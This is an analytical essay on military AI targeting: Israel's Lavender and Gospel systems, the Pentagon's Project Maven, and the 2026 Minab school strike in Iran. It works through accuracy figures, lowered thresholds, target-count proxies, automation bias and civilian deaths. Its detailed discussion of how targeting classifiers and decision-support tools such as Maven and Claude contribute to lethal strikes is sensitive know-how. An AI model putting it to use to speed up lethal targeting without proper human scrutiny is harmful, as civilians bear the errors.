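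The military has held the same position since the story broke. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database". *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) contrasts this reply with the press accounts. Wood and colleagues report that Israel has likened the software to a glorified Excel sheet. On 3 April 2024, the IDF said it did not use "an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", according to The Washington Times (2024).

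That last denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Col. Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. +972 and Local Call obtained footage and slides of the lecture. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." He also said that people make the final decisions and that the military first used the system in May 2021. The lecture shows that the military had built a classifier of this type, but it does not prove that Lavender works this way, because he does not name Lavender in the passages that +972 quotes.

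The rest of the disagreement is partly because the IDF describe what their procedures require, while the officers describe what they did. Both accounts could be true if commanders relaxed the rules or staff ignored them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that targeting procedures are believed to differ between sectors and commanders. Some support for the idea that review was a problem also comes from outside +972. The Jerusalem Post summarises a Washington Post report that senior Israeli officers debated whether AI recommendations received enough scrutiny.

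The military could settle much of this by publishing how long analysts spent on each nomination and how many nominations they rejected. Its statement gives neither figure. It also gives no error rate, so the only public estimate of Lavender's accuracy comes from the officers.

### What "90% accurate" could mean

The officers said that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on its list would have been wrongly included. The number of deaths from these errors could be lower, because the military did not strike everyone on the list, or higher, because its strikes also killed families.

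According to +972 Magazine, intelligence personnel manually checked a random sample of several hundred targets that Lavender had selected. When 90% proved correct, the military approved the system for general use. Because the sample included only people Lavender had flagged, the 90% estimates precision, not the miss rate. Sampling error is a minor concern here, unlike in the NSA's test on seven couriers. With a sample of 300, the 95% confidence interval would be 86% to 93%, which implies roughly 2,600 to 5,100 wrong names among 37,000.

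Who judged the answers, and on what evidence, matters more. The checkers worked for the organisation that had built the list. If they relied on the same phone records that had raised a man's score, as the checks in the SKYNET slides did, they would also have confirmed many of the errors. Nobody has reported that the checkers had access to captured membership rolls or any other evidence independent of the surveillance data.

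They may also have tested for the wrong thing. The article describes the 90% as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", while B. took the other 10% to be people outside Hamas's *military wing*. Hamas also ran Gaza's government. Suppose that 90% of the sample had some affiliation, but one in six of those were police officers or other civilian staff. Then only 75% of the sample would belong to the military wing, and at that rate a list of 37,000 would include 9,250 people who did not. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) lists loose definitions of a military target and the 10% error as separate factors behind Lavender's harm. But the two are hard to separate, because the definition determines which flags count as errors.

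One of Abraham's sources spoke of about 40,000 suspected Hamas militants, which allows a rough check on whether Lavender's accuracy is plausible. If 90% of its 37,000 flags were correct, Lavender had found 33,300 militants, or 83% of them, while wrongly flagging only 0.16% of everyone else. The SKYNET analysts' first random forest had a similar false positive rate, 0.18%, but missed half of the couriers. Lavender may have been that much better, since Israel has far more data on Gaza than the NSA had on Pakistan. Militants were also far more common in Gaza, at about one resident in 58, than couriers were in Pakistan, so a similar false positive rate could still give high precision. Even so, this accuracy would be impressive for a system looking for junior men whom Israel had not been tracking.

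### Lowering the threshold to fill the list

Even a sound check applies only to the list that the checkers sampled, and this list kept changing. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold." He said that the list peaked at 37,000 and that its size depended on where the military set the threshold. The check took place about two weeks into the war, and no source says what the threshold was at the time.

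Lowering a threshold adds names that the system rates as less likely to be correct. Imagine a list of 20,000 names, of which 90% are correct. The military wants more, so it lowers the threshold and adds 17,000 names, of which 60% are correct. The full list is now 76% correct and contains 8,800 wrong names, rather than the 3,700 it would contain if 90% were still correct. An officer who reviews one of the new names and remembers that the system is "90% accurate" is badly overconfident, because the chance that the name is wrong is four in ten, not one in ten.

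At times the military also defined a Hamas operative more broadly, B. said, and Lavender then listed police officers and civil defence personnel, "on whom it would be a shame to waste bombs". This change is potentially worse than a lower threshold, because a new accuracy check that used the broader definition would not detect it. The checkers would mark a civil defence worker on the list as correct.

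The officers attributed all this to constant demand for targets. B. recalled superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets." One source told Abraham that the military valued quantity over quality, which led it to target private houses. There were only a few hundred rocket launchers, ammunition stores and tunnels to find, but if Hamas had 40,000 militants, each had a home that could be added as a target.

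The demand for more targets may have started with Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) retells the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the army had struck 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Netanyahu replied that he did not care about targets and told him to bring down buildings.

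Alignment researchers would call the number of targets a proxy. It is an easy measure of progress against an armed group, but it can rise without the group getting weaker. Analysts can raise it slowly by finding better evidence, or someone can raise it immediately, without consequences for themselves, by moving the threshold. A sensible precaution would be to have people who are not accountable for the daily number of strikes set the threshold, and to require a new accuracy check whenever it changes.

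### The Gospel

The Gospel met the same demand by nominating buildings. The IDF say they first used it operationally in 2021. Wood and colleagues say it covers buildings, bridges, tunnels, power installations and other infrastructure. Much of the early reporting came from an investigation by +972 and Local Call in November 2023. According to Common Dreams, the investigation drew on seven current and former intelligence officials, one of whom spoke of a "mass assassination factory".

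According to *When Algorithms Decide Who is a Target* (Kozlovski, 2024), that investigation reported that the Gospel let the military produce 100 new targets a day. GRIP (2025), a Belgian research group, puts the figure at up to 100 a day, compared with the 50 or so a *year* that human analysts used to identify. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets a daily maximum against a yearly average. Both figures also measure only speed, not how many of the nominated buildings had a military use.

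The Gospel alone cannot account for the pace of the bombing. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, about 430 a day. At 100 a day, the Gospel would have supplied 3,500, less than a quarter. The rest must have come from existing target lists, Lavender, requests from ground troops and ordinary analysis, in proportions that nobody outside the military knows. An early commentary by RUSI urged caution about the role of Israel's military AI and doubted that the IDF would use a highly autonomous system.

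The military's description of the Gospel raises a separate specification problem. Military procedures define a military objective as an object that makes "an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use. The Gospel, however, suggests objects with a greater potential for "military affiliation". A weapons store meets both descriptions, but a block of flats where one militant sleeps has a kind of military affiliation and may contribute nothing to military action. The analyst is supposed to reject suggestions that meet only the second description, so this check depends heavily on how much time the analyst has when suggestions arrive at 100 a day.

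OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (December 2023) reported both Israel's statement that AI allowed precise targeting and an independent estimate that the war had damaged or destroyed one in three of Gaza's buildings. Ben Daniel reports that United Nations satellite analysis put the share at 78% by July 2025. He argues that Israel could not have caused destruction on this scale without AI. GRIP thinks the result might have been the same without AI, but that it is impossible to say.

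GRIP's position is safer, because an air force can flatten a city without a classifier, and Netanyahu's reported remark suggests that he would have been content with that. Ben Daniel's argument is better on procedure. Halevi's answer implies that the army wanted approved targets before it bombed, and software that quickly nominates targets lets an army keep that requirement while bombing much faster. In Ben Daniel's view, the result was mass bombardment that looked like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions.

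### Classifier errors and command decisions

Most of the civilian deaths that the officers described would have happened even if Lavender had made no mistakes, because they followed from commanders' decisions. The military chose to target junior militants and to attack them at home. It chose unguided bombs, which brought down the whole building, because guided ones were expensive and scarce. It also set in advance how many civilians a strike could kill. Two sources put the early limit for a junior militant at 15 and 20. B. said it fell to five after the first week and later rose again. The military denies this and says it assesses every strike individually.

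An officer called A. gave the example of a house containing one militant and ten civilians. The table applies this example to 100 strikes and assumes each strike kills everyone in the house. The last column counts the men Lavender wrongly identified and the people killed with them.

| Precision | Civilians with each target | Civilians killed | Killed through wrong identification |
|---|---|---|---|
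| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | 1,010 | 110 |
| 50% | 10 | 1,050 | 550 |
| 90% | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With ten civilians in each house, a perfect classifier would reduce the number of civilians killed in 100 strikes from 1,010 to 1,000. It would save more lives if the military cancelled the ten mistaken strikes and did not replace them, but one officer said that if a strike fell through, he moved on to the next of 36,000 names. Attacking the same men when they were alone would reduce the number from 1,010 to 10 without any improvement to the software.

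American practice shows that the Israeli limits on civilian deaths were a choice. Peter Gersten, a US general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State, said in 2021 that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission. The permitted number was typically zero for a low-level commander and would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. The deadliest Israeli strikes the officers described targeted senior commanders, whom the army could identify without Lavender. According to one source, the army authorised the deaths of about 300 civilians to kill Ayman Nofal, who led Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade.

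After the Lavender story appeared, experts in international law and AI warfare told +972 Magazine that the killing resulted from human decisions. Woodcock and Rehak go further, arguing that using such software leads to systematic violations of international humanitarian law. But Human Rights Watch, in its news release *Gaza*, says that Israeli forces violate the laws of war if they act on these tools without sufficient scrutiny or further information and the resulting attacks harm civilians.

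The classifier still mattered, because a rule that permits 15 civilian deaths for each junior militant does far more damage when the military has a list of 37,000 names than when it knows of 50 junior militants. Ben Daniel notes that Israeli bombs killed more unintended victims as they became more accurate, because accuracy became an argument for using them more often. A more accurate Lavender might have led to more unintended deaths in the same way.

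### The NAZA testimony

Further testimony appeared in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor that the Guardian co-produced. The title is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. In +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), the directors write that they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. One said that in hundreds of cases he knew a family was at home, and could hear a television or a crying baby, before he cleared the strike. The directors conclude that the killing of civilians was deliberate and that in many cases the supposed target was not there.

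If this officer's account is true, surveillance showed him who would die, so better detection would not have saved those families. The film, though, supports the 2024 reporting on Lavender less than 24 witnesses might suggest. Abraham worked on both, and the directors say they had already published some of the testimony in their articles, so some of the witnesses may be the same people. The interviewees did at least have different motives, since some felt guilt or shame and others were proud of their work.

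The IDF rejected the film's allegations on 11 September and said that nobody could verify whether the witnesses had served in the military. Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026) reports that the military also denied approving a strike expected to kill 500 civilians. Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026) reports that, in a longer rebuttal on 1 October, the military denied that it had let AI select targets or had ignored the outcomes of strikes. By then its objection to the witnesses had shifted. i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026) reports that the IDF called their testimony uncorroborated and said it came from "junior intelligence personnel".

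That objection is fair for claims about national strategy, which junior staff would seldom hear discussed, but it is much weaker against an officer's account of his own work, such as how long he spent on a name and what he checked before approving it.

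## Project Maven: detecting objects in drone video

Project Maven is the Pentagon programme that brought object detectors to American drone operations. Its detectors mark vehicles, people and buildings in pictures, so analysts can check their output more easily than Lavender's. Much of the programme's history became public only in 2026, in *Project Maven*, a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. Kraus (2026), reviewing the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, notes that Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests for years. Most public figures on its performance therefore come from journalists.

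### How the detectors learned

By 2017 American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. In a podcast interview, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson mentions a team of five who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, wanted software to search the video. One of his colleagues paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. This persuaded Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, to approve the project in April 2017.

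To train a detector, people draw a box around each object in thousands of still images and label it "vehicle", "person" and so on. The model predicts boxes for the same images, and the training software adjusts the model to bring its boxes closer to the human ones. One algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book.

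Maven's first models were trained on thousands of hours of footage of Somalia. In December 2017 the team installed them at Baledogle, a Somali airbase used by US special forces. Manson says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers".

The software failed at first. It processed each frame of video separately, so the marks flickered. At 30 frames a second, an object that the model detects in 90% of frames loses its mark for three frames every second. The models also marked far too much, and once labelled clouds as flying school buses. The operators disconnected the models.

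The Maven team then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work alongside the operators. Together they settled practical questions, such as whether to mark a person with an outlined box or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on his shoulder. Opinion began to change during a live raid, when a model marked someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. But Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

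### What a box and its score establish

For each frame, a detector produces a list of boxes, each with a label and a score, usually between 0 and 1. The display shows only the boxes that score above a threshold. A "vehicle" box scored 0.9 resembles the vehicles in the training images more closely than one scored 0.5, but the score can be read as a probability only if somebody has calibrated it on similar footage. Detections in consecutive frames are not independent evidence, because the frames are almost the same. A rock that looks like a building in one frame will probably look like one in the next.

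Detecting a vehicle does not identify the people inside it. Even a perfect detector would correctly give a farmer's van and a fighter's van the same label. Determining whether the driver is a lawful target requires other evidence, such as where the van came from or what its passengers were doing earlier.

The absence of a detection is also weak evidence that no one is there. For example, if a detector misses 40% of people but has no false positives, a courtyard that had a 50% chance of containing a person still has a 29% chance of containing one when no box appears.

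### Accuracy in unfamiliar terrain

The best-known accuracy figures date from 2024, when Bloomberg reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts of the XVIII Airborne Corps. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. These figures are out of date because the models have changed. They also leave out false positives, so they are not enough to calculate Maven's precision.

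That omission may explain why early reports of Maven's accuracy look inconsistent. Trials in the Middle East in December 2017 reached about 80% accuracy after a week, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, while most detections in Somalia were wrong. Both could be true of a single model. If it marks 80 of 100 real objects and also marks 100 rocks and trees, it finds 80% of the objects, but 56% of its marks are mistakes.

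The fall in bad weather is a case of distribution shift. A detector learns whatever features separated objects from their surroundings in its training images. If those images show people on dusty yellow ground, the model can rely on contrasts that disappear in front of thick green jungle. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines for this reason. The first generation dropped below 30% in new terrain, and at times below 10%, according to figures from Manson's book relayed by the news site Bot Mutiny in *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026).

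Manson told Fresh Air (2026), an American radio programme, that the Army was using models trained on images of Middle Eastern sand to find Russian tanks in the snow in Ukraine in 2022. Some of those tanks had also lost their turrets, and a model trained only on intact tanks may not recognise them.

Performance improved after American staff gathered new satellite images, including pictures of the column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and had engineers retrain the algorithms overnight. But retraining requires images of the new conditions, so a detector is likely to perform worst in the first days of a war, when commanders most want targets. The poor performance may not be visible on the display, because the model still produces boxes and scores. To measure it, somebody has to label a sample of local images and count the errors.

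Manson's book gives a newer figure for false positives. Long after Maven was deployed in Ukraine, it still made ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it searched. If it also found 60% of real military vehicles, only about 6% of its detections would be correct in an area with one such vehicle per square kilometre. Around a large armoured unit, with 20 vehicles per square kilometre, 55% would be correct. An analyst searching quiet countryside would spend nearly all of his time rejecting mistakes. One officer described his reviewing to Manson as "Accept. Accept. Accept.", a habit that would be dangerous in such an area.

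### The van at Barisha

On 26 October 2019, US special operations forces raided the compound where the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi was hiding, near Barisha, a village in north-western Syria. Most American surveillance focused on the compound. According to Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, identifies the vehicle as a van carrying three Syrian men. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third man, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right hand and later part of the arm, and his left hand was badly injured.

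Barakat said the three were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military said they were enemy combatants. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, told reporters that the van was "one of the vehicles that displayed hostile intent". Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, later called the allegations of civilian casualties "not credible".

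The American broadcaster NPR sued for the Pentagon's confidential 2020 report on the strike and described it in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties in Baghdadi raid* (Michigan Public, 2023). The military argued that the men ignored warning fire. Troops watched the van drive 165 metres towards American soldiers and did not try to stop it. An aircraft then fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of the van, and the attack followed. Even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road.

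The other evidence was no stronger. A pilot thought he saw secondary explosions, which would suggest weapons on board, but the investigators could not establish what he had seen. They apparently never contacted Barakat. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex of any intelligence that the men were combatants, but Central Command found no record that anyone wrote it. MPR News' *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians in its 2019 Baghdadi raid* (2024) reported that Central Command had opened a second review. Central Command never released the results.

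Maven's role is less well documented than the strike. NPR's account of the Pentagon report does not mention AI, and McKenzie's phrase implies that more than one vehicle seemed hostile that night. Linking the detection to this van therefore depends on Manson's sources and on Shabibi's use of her book.

If the link is right, the detector correctly marked a vehicle, and neither higher accuracy nor better calibration would have saved the men. The mistake, if Barakat is telling the truth, came when troops treated failure to stop as a sign of hostility. Alignment research would call this a bad proxy, because a driver with two seconds to react will fail to stop whether he is a fighter or a farm labourer. Oversight also failed afterwards, since nobody seriously checked whether the men had been hostile.

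Better detection can make this kind of mistake more common. In a hypothetical raid, there are 20 civilian vehicles nearby, and troops wrongly judge one in ten of those they notice to be hostile. If they notice ten, they will attack one on average. If a detector helps them notice 18, they will attack nearly two, although their judgement is no worse. The detector would also reveal more vehicles that really were hostile, which is why a commander would want it. But troops must still judge whether the people in each extra vehicle are hostile, and the detector doesn't improve that judgement.

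### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published Shabibi's investigation, which compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven's arrival in December 2017. The Intercept's headline was *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Bot Mutiny summarises the counts:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
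|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19, but that rise may partly reflect chance. If the risk that a strike would harm civilians had stayed the same, a gap as large as the one in the last row would still occur roughly one time in four.

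The US military disputes the counts. By early 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in April 2018, from more than a decade of operations in Somalia. But The Intercept (2020) obtained internal documents showing that the command had tracked reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019. Airwars' figures have weaknesses too. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several countries operate in Somalia, and that a Somali government reference to "international partners" does not prove an American role.

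Even perfect counts could not show that Maven caused the increase, because the rules for strikes had also changed. According to The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About*, President Trump signed a directive in March 2017 that made parts of the country an "area of active hostilities" and let commanders attack more freely. Previously they had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The looser rules covered all of the "after" period but only about the last eight months of the "before" period. Even without AI, they would be expected to produce more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

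The date Maven arrived is also a poor indicator of when it was used. Operators disconnected the first models, so some of the strikes in the "after" period were probably made without them.

A fairer test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same place and under the same rules. The public doesn't have the records to do this, and the military may not have them either. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) covers the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed in Iraq in February 2024 during a wave of US strikes on more than 85 targets. Central Command's chief technology officer had said that Maven helped to find targets for those strikes. Asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played a part, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this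 strike was one of those the officer had described.

This is hard to excuse because the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven, already puts a standard disclosure on intelligence products made with AI. Keeping that label with the target's file through to the strike report would take little extra work. Shabibi concedes that significant conclusions about AI's role in civilian harm are "nigh impossible" without such information. He also writes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The missing records are as much a problem for Maven's defenders as for its critics.

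### The case for Maven

The evidence that Maven saves time is good. The XVIII Airborne Corps sent Ukrainian forces 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on its busiest day. Ukrainian forces hit one target 18 minutes after the Americans identified it. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that a team of 20 had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell used for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. His agency had an interest in a favorable comparison. Much of the gain may also come from software that combines and shares data rather than from the detectors.

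Speed also explains why an army might want a detector that is less accurate than its own analysts. If the analysts have time to watch a fifth of the video and find 84% of the objects in it, they will find about 17% of all the objects. A detector that runs on all of the video and finds 60% of the objects would find more than three times as many, and the analysts could spend their time checking the objects it marks.

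The evidence that Maven spares civilians is much weaker. The best example involves a shepherd who walked into view as American forces were about to launch a drone strike. An analyst took 40 seconds to notice him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. This is encouraging, but it is one recording, replayed by people who already knew that it contained a shepherd. It doesn't show how often Maven would miss such a person or mark one who wasn't there.

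Other arguments rely on what might have happened. After a US drone strike carried out without Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, a member of the Maven team wrote that the ten would have been alive if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. He blamed resistance at Google, which had left the programme after its employees protested in 2018. A detector might have helped if the crew had failed to see someone, but correctly marking a car and several people would not have shown that the people were civilians. One Google engineer who opposed the contract complained that people always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how".

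A person detected near a target is a reason to hold fire, and if the detection is wrong, the usual result is a delay. An army could therefore use the same model with a low threshold for warning about possible bystanders and a higher one for nominating targets. The delay might let a real target escape, so commanders would have to decide how many false warnings to tolerate. Inside Story's review of Manson's book says that Maven's team mainly wanted to prevent deaths among soldiers and doesn't seem to have given much attention to civilian casualties.

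## The Minab school strike: an outdated target record

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard navy base and had once been part of it. American target records still listed the building as military. AI software helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets that day, and officials and journalists disagree about whether it contributed to this mistake.

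Airwars (2026) has named at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. Iranian officials at first gave totals of up to 175, and in April the local prosecutor put the number at 156. When teachers heard that bombs were falling on Tehran, they began phoning parents to ask them to collect their children, according to a reconstruction by AP (2026), and some parents died at the school. A Red Crescent doctor quoted by Airwars said that staff moved a group of pupils into the prayer room after the first missile, and that the second missile hit that area.

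The United States has not formally accepted responsibility for the strike. President Trump first blamed Iran, and said in June that he did not think American forces had done it. But The New York Times (2026) had reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which neither Iran nor Israel has.

### How a school stayed on the target list

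Satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside the naval compound. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* reports that a wall cut the building off from the compound in 2015 and that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016. A play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. According to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a satellite image from December 2025, two months before the strike, shows dozens of people apparently playing in the courtyard.

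The American record did not change. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, each with its own number and an organisation responsible for keeping it up to date. The organisation responsible for this building was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China. A former defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that once a building is in the database, it may go without another review until someone considers striking it.

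At least one analyst noticed the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says the analyst recorded the changes in 2019 in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. The people who developed targets never saw the note. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

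The Decoder also cites a report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it was recent enough to show the school, because the play area had been visible since 2017. Either newer images or a careful look at the old ones would have helped identify the school.

The DIA sent Central Command data that coded the building as a military target, and officers there used it to create the coordinates. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times in March that it had not yet established why officers used outdated information or who had failed to verify it. It is also unclear what the planners thought they were attacking. One person familiar with the strike told The Washington Post that the records identified the building as a factory. Another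 mentioned an arms depot in the same area but did not know whether officials had mistaken the school for it.

Cohen reports in a later CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that critical databases carried warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. If this is right, the commanders already had a reason to doubt the list. But if the warnings covered much of it, the commanders could not have told from them which entries were wrong.

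### What Maven did in the war

Palantir's Maven Smart System grew out of the drone-video programme described in the previous section, but it now does more than detect objects. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explains that it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. Commanders could request lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and have the system rank them by strategic importance. It could then propose a unit, a direction of attack and a weapon for each target. After a strike, it could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

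Those lists were based partly on existing records. Defense One (2026) reports that Maven generates targets by cross-referencing public information with classified information, such as the DIA's databases.

O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. The White House put the total after 38 days at more than 13,000, an average of about 340 a day.

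The pace of 1,000 targets in a day was possible because planners had identified targets in advance. The United States had planned for a possible war with Iran for decades, and the Israeli military says that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before this war. Planners added hundreds more in the final weeks. Maven mainly sped up the steps between listing targets and attacking them, such as ranking the targets and assigning weapons. Checking that a listed building still had a military use was a separate task, and nothing in these accounts suggests that Maven did it.

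### Whether Maven or Claude chose the school

Sources disagree about whether Maven recommended the site. The Washington Post says Maven identified and ranked the targets for the American operation and supplied precise coordinates. Klare writes that the school had been on an "AI-generated target list" without adequate human supervision, but in the same passage he calls AI's role in the strike unclear. In the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) says the compound probably came from a list the military had built up over decades. He adds that the military currently uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, and a naval base is neither. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list.

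These accounts may be compatible. If Maven takes entries from the DIA's database, a building that an analyst listed in 2010 could appear on a commander's screen in 2026 as a suggestion from Maven, even though no model had ever classified it as military. None of the reports shows that a classifier misclassified the school or that Maven recommended it.

The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is even less clear. Palantir's software has included it since late 2024. Albergotti says that Claude scans and summarises documents for Maven. The New York Times says that it works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. That figure is so close to the total that American forces struck that it may be the output of the whole system, not of Claude alone.

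Anthropic's chief executive said in an interview that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's AI to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA. By then, the company was in a legal dispute with the government over its refusal to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Those limits would not have prevented the Minab strike, because people approved the targets. A three-star commander usually approves targets after legal advisers review them.

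A language model could have made this mistake either more or less likely. If Claude summarised a file on the compound and omitted the date of the evidence, an officer reading the summary would have had less reason to doubt it. A model asked to search public sources for the site might have found the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. There are no reports of either.

### Human error or a chain of failures

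In the weeks after the strike, most accounts blamed people. Officials told The New York Times that the error was probably a human one of a kind common in war, and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can process far more satellite imagery and public information than human analysts can.

The Minab strike has a close precedent from long before Maven. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

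Albergotti's argument is persuasive about where the wrong label came from, but weaker as a defence of the AI the military was using. An AI system could have found the school, but there is no sign that Maven, the system in use, did. His sources mostly described how the United States normally selects targets, and could not say which checks anyone had carried out on this one.

In September 2026, Bloomberg published a broader explanation, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry, which Erfan (2026) summarises in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The investigators found that outdated intelligence and imagery, cuts to civilian-protection staff and overreliance on AI had all contributed. With Maven, staff built and vetted lists of proposed targets in minutes rather than hours. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old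 or inconsistent intelligence about the Minab site, but it did not. Erfan's headline overstates the officials' account, since they described AI as one of several causes and the Pentagon has published no findings.

Bloomberg's account adds to the earlier ones more than it contradicts them. The officials who spoke in March explained how the school came to have a military label, and AI probably had nothing to do with that. Bloomberg's sources also explained why nobody corrected the label. Some staff apparently thought the software would do it. This is a form of automation bias in which people take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong.

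A calculation with invented numbers shows why that is dangerous. Suppose one target record in 50 is wrong, and officers believe Maven flags 90% of the wrong ones. They will then put the chance of an error in an unflagged record at about 1 in 490. But if Maven does not check for outdated records at all, the chance is still 1 in 50. Among 1,000 targets, the officers would expect about two undetected errors, but there would be 20.

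Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This may accurately describe the company's duties, but it is not reassuring, because some users thought the software looked for bad intelligence while Palantir thought that was someone else's job. Either arrangement could have worked if everyone had known which one applied.

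After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify the target and for mistakes human reviewers missed. Erfan treats this as a fix for the gap the investigators described. The addition suggests that Palantir could have built such a check earlier if the military had asked for one. It is not an admission of fault, because companies also improve products after accidents they did not cause.

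The feature might still have missed the school, because it can find inconsistencies only in information it can access, and the 2019 note was in a separate tool. If every record available to Maven described the building as military, the feature would have found no inconsistency. To detect the error, it would have needed the note, recent imagery or a search of public sources.

### An inquiry without a published report

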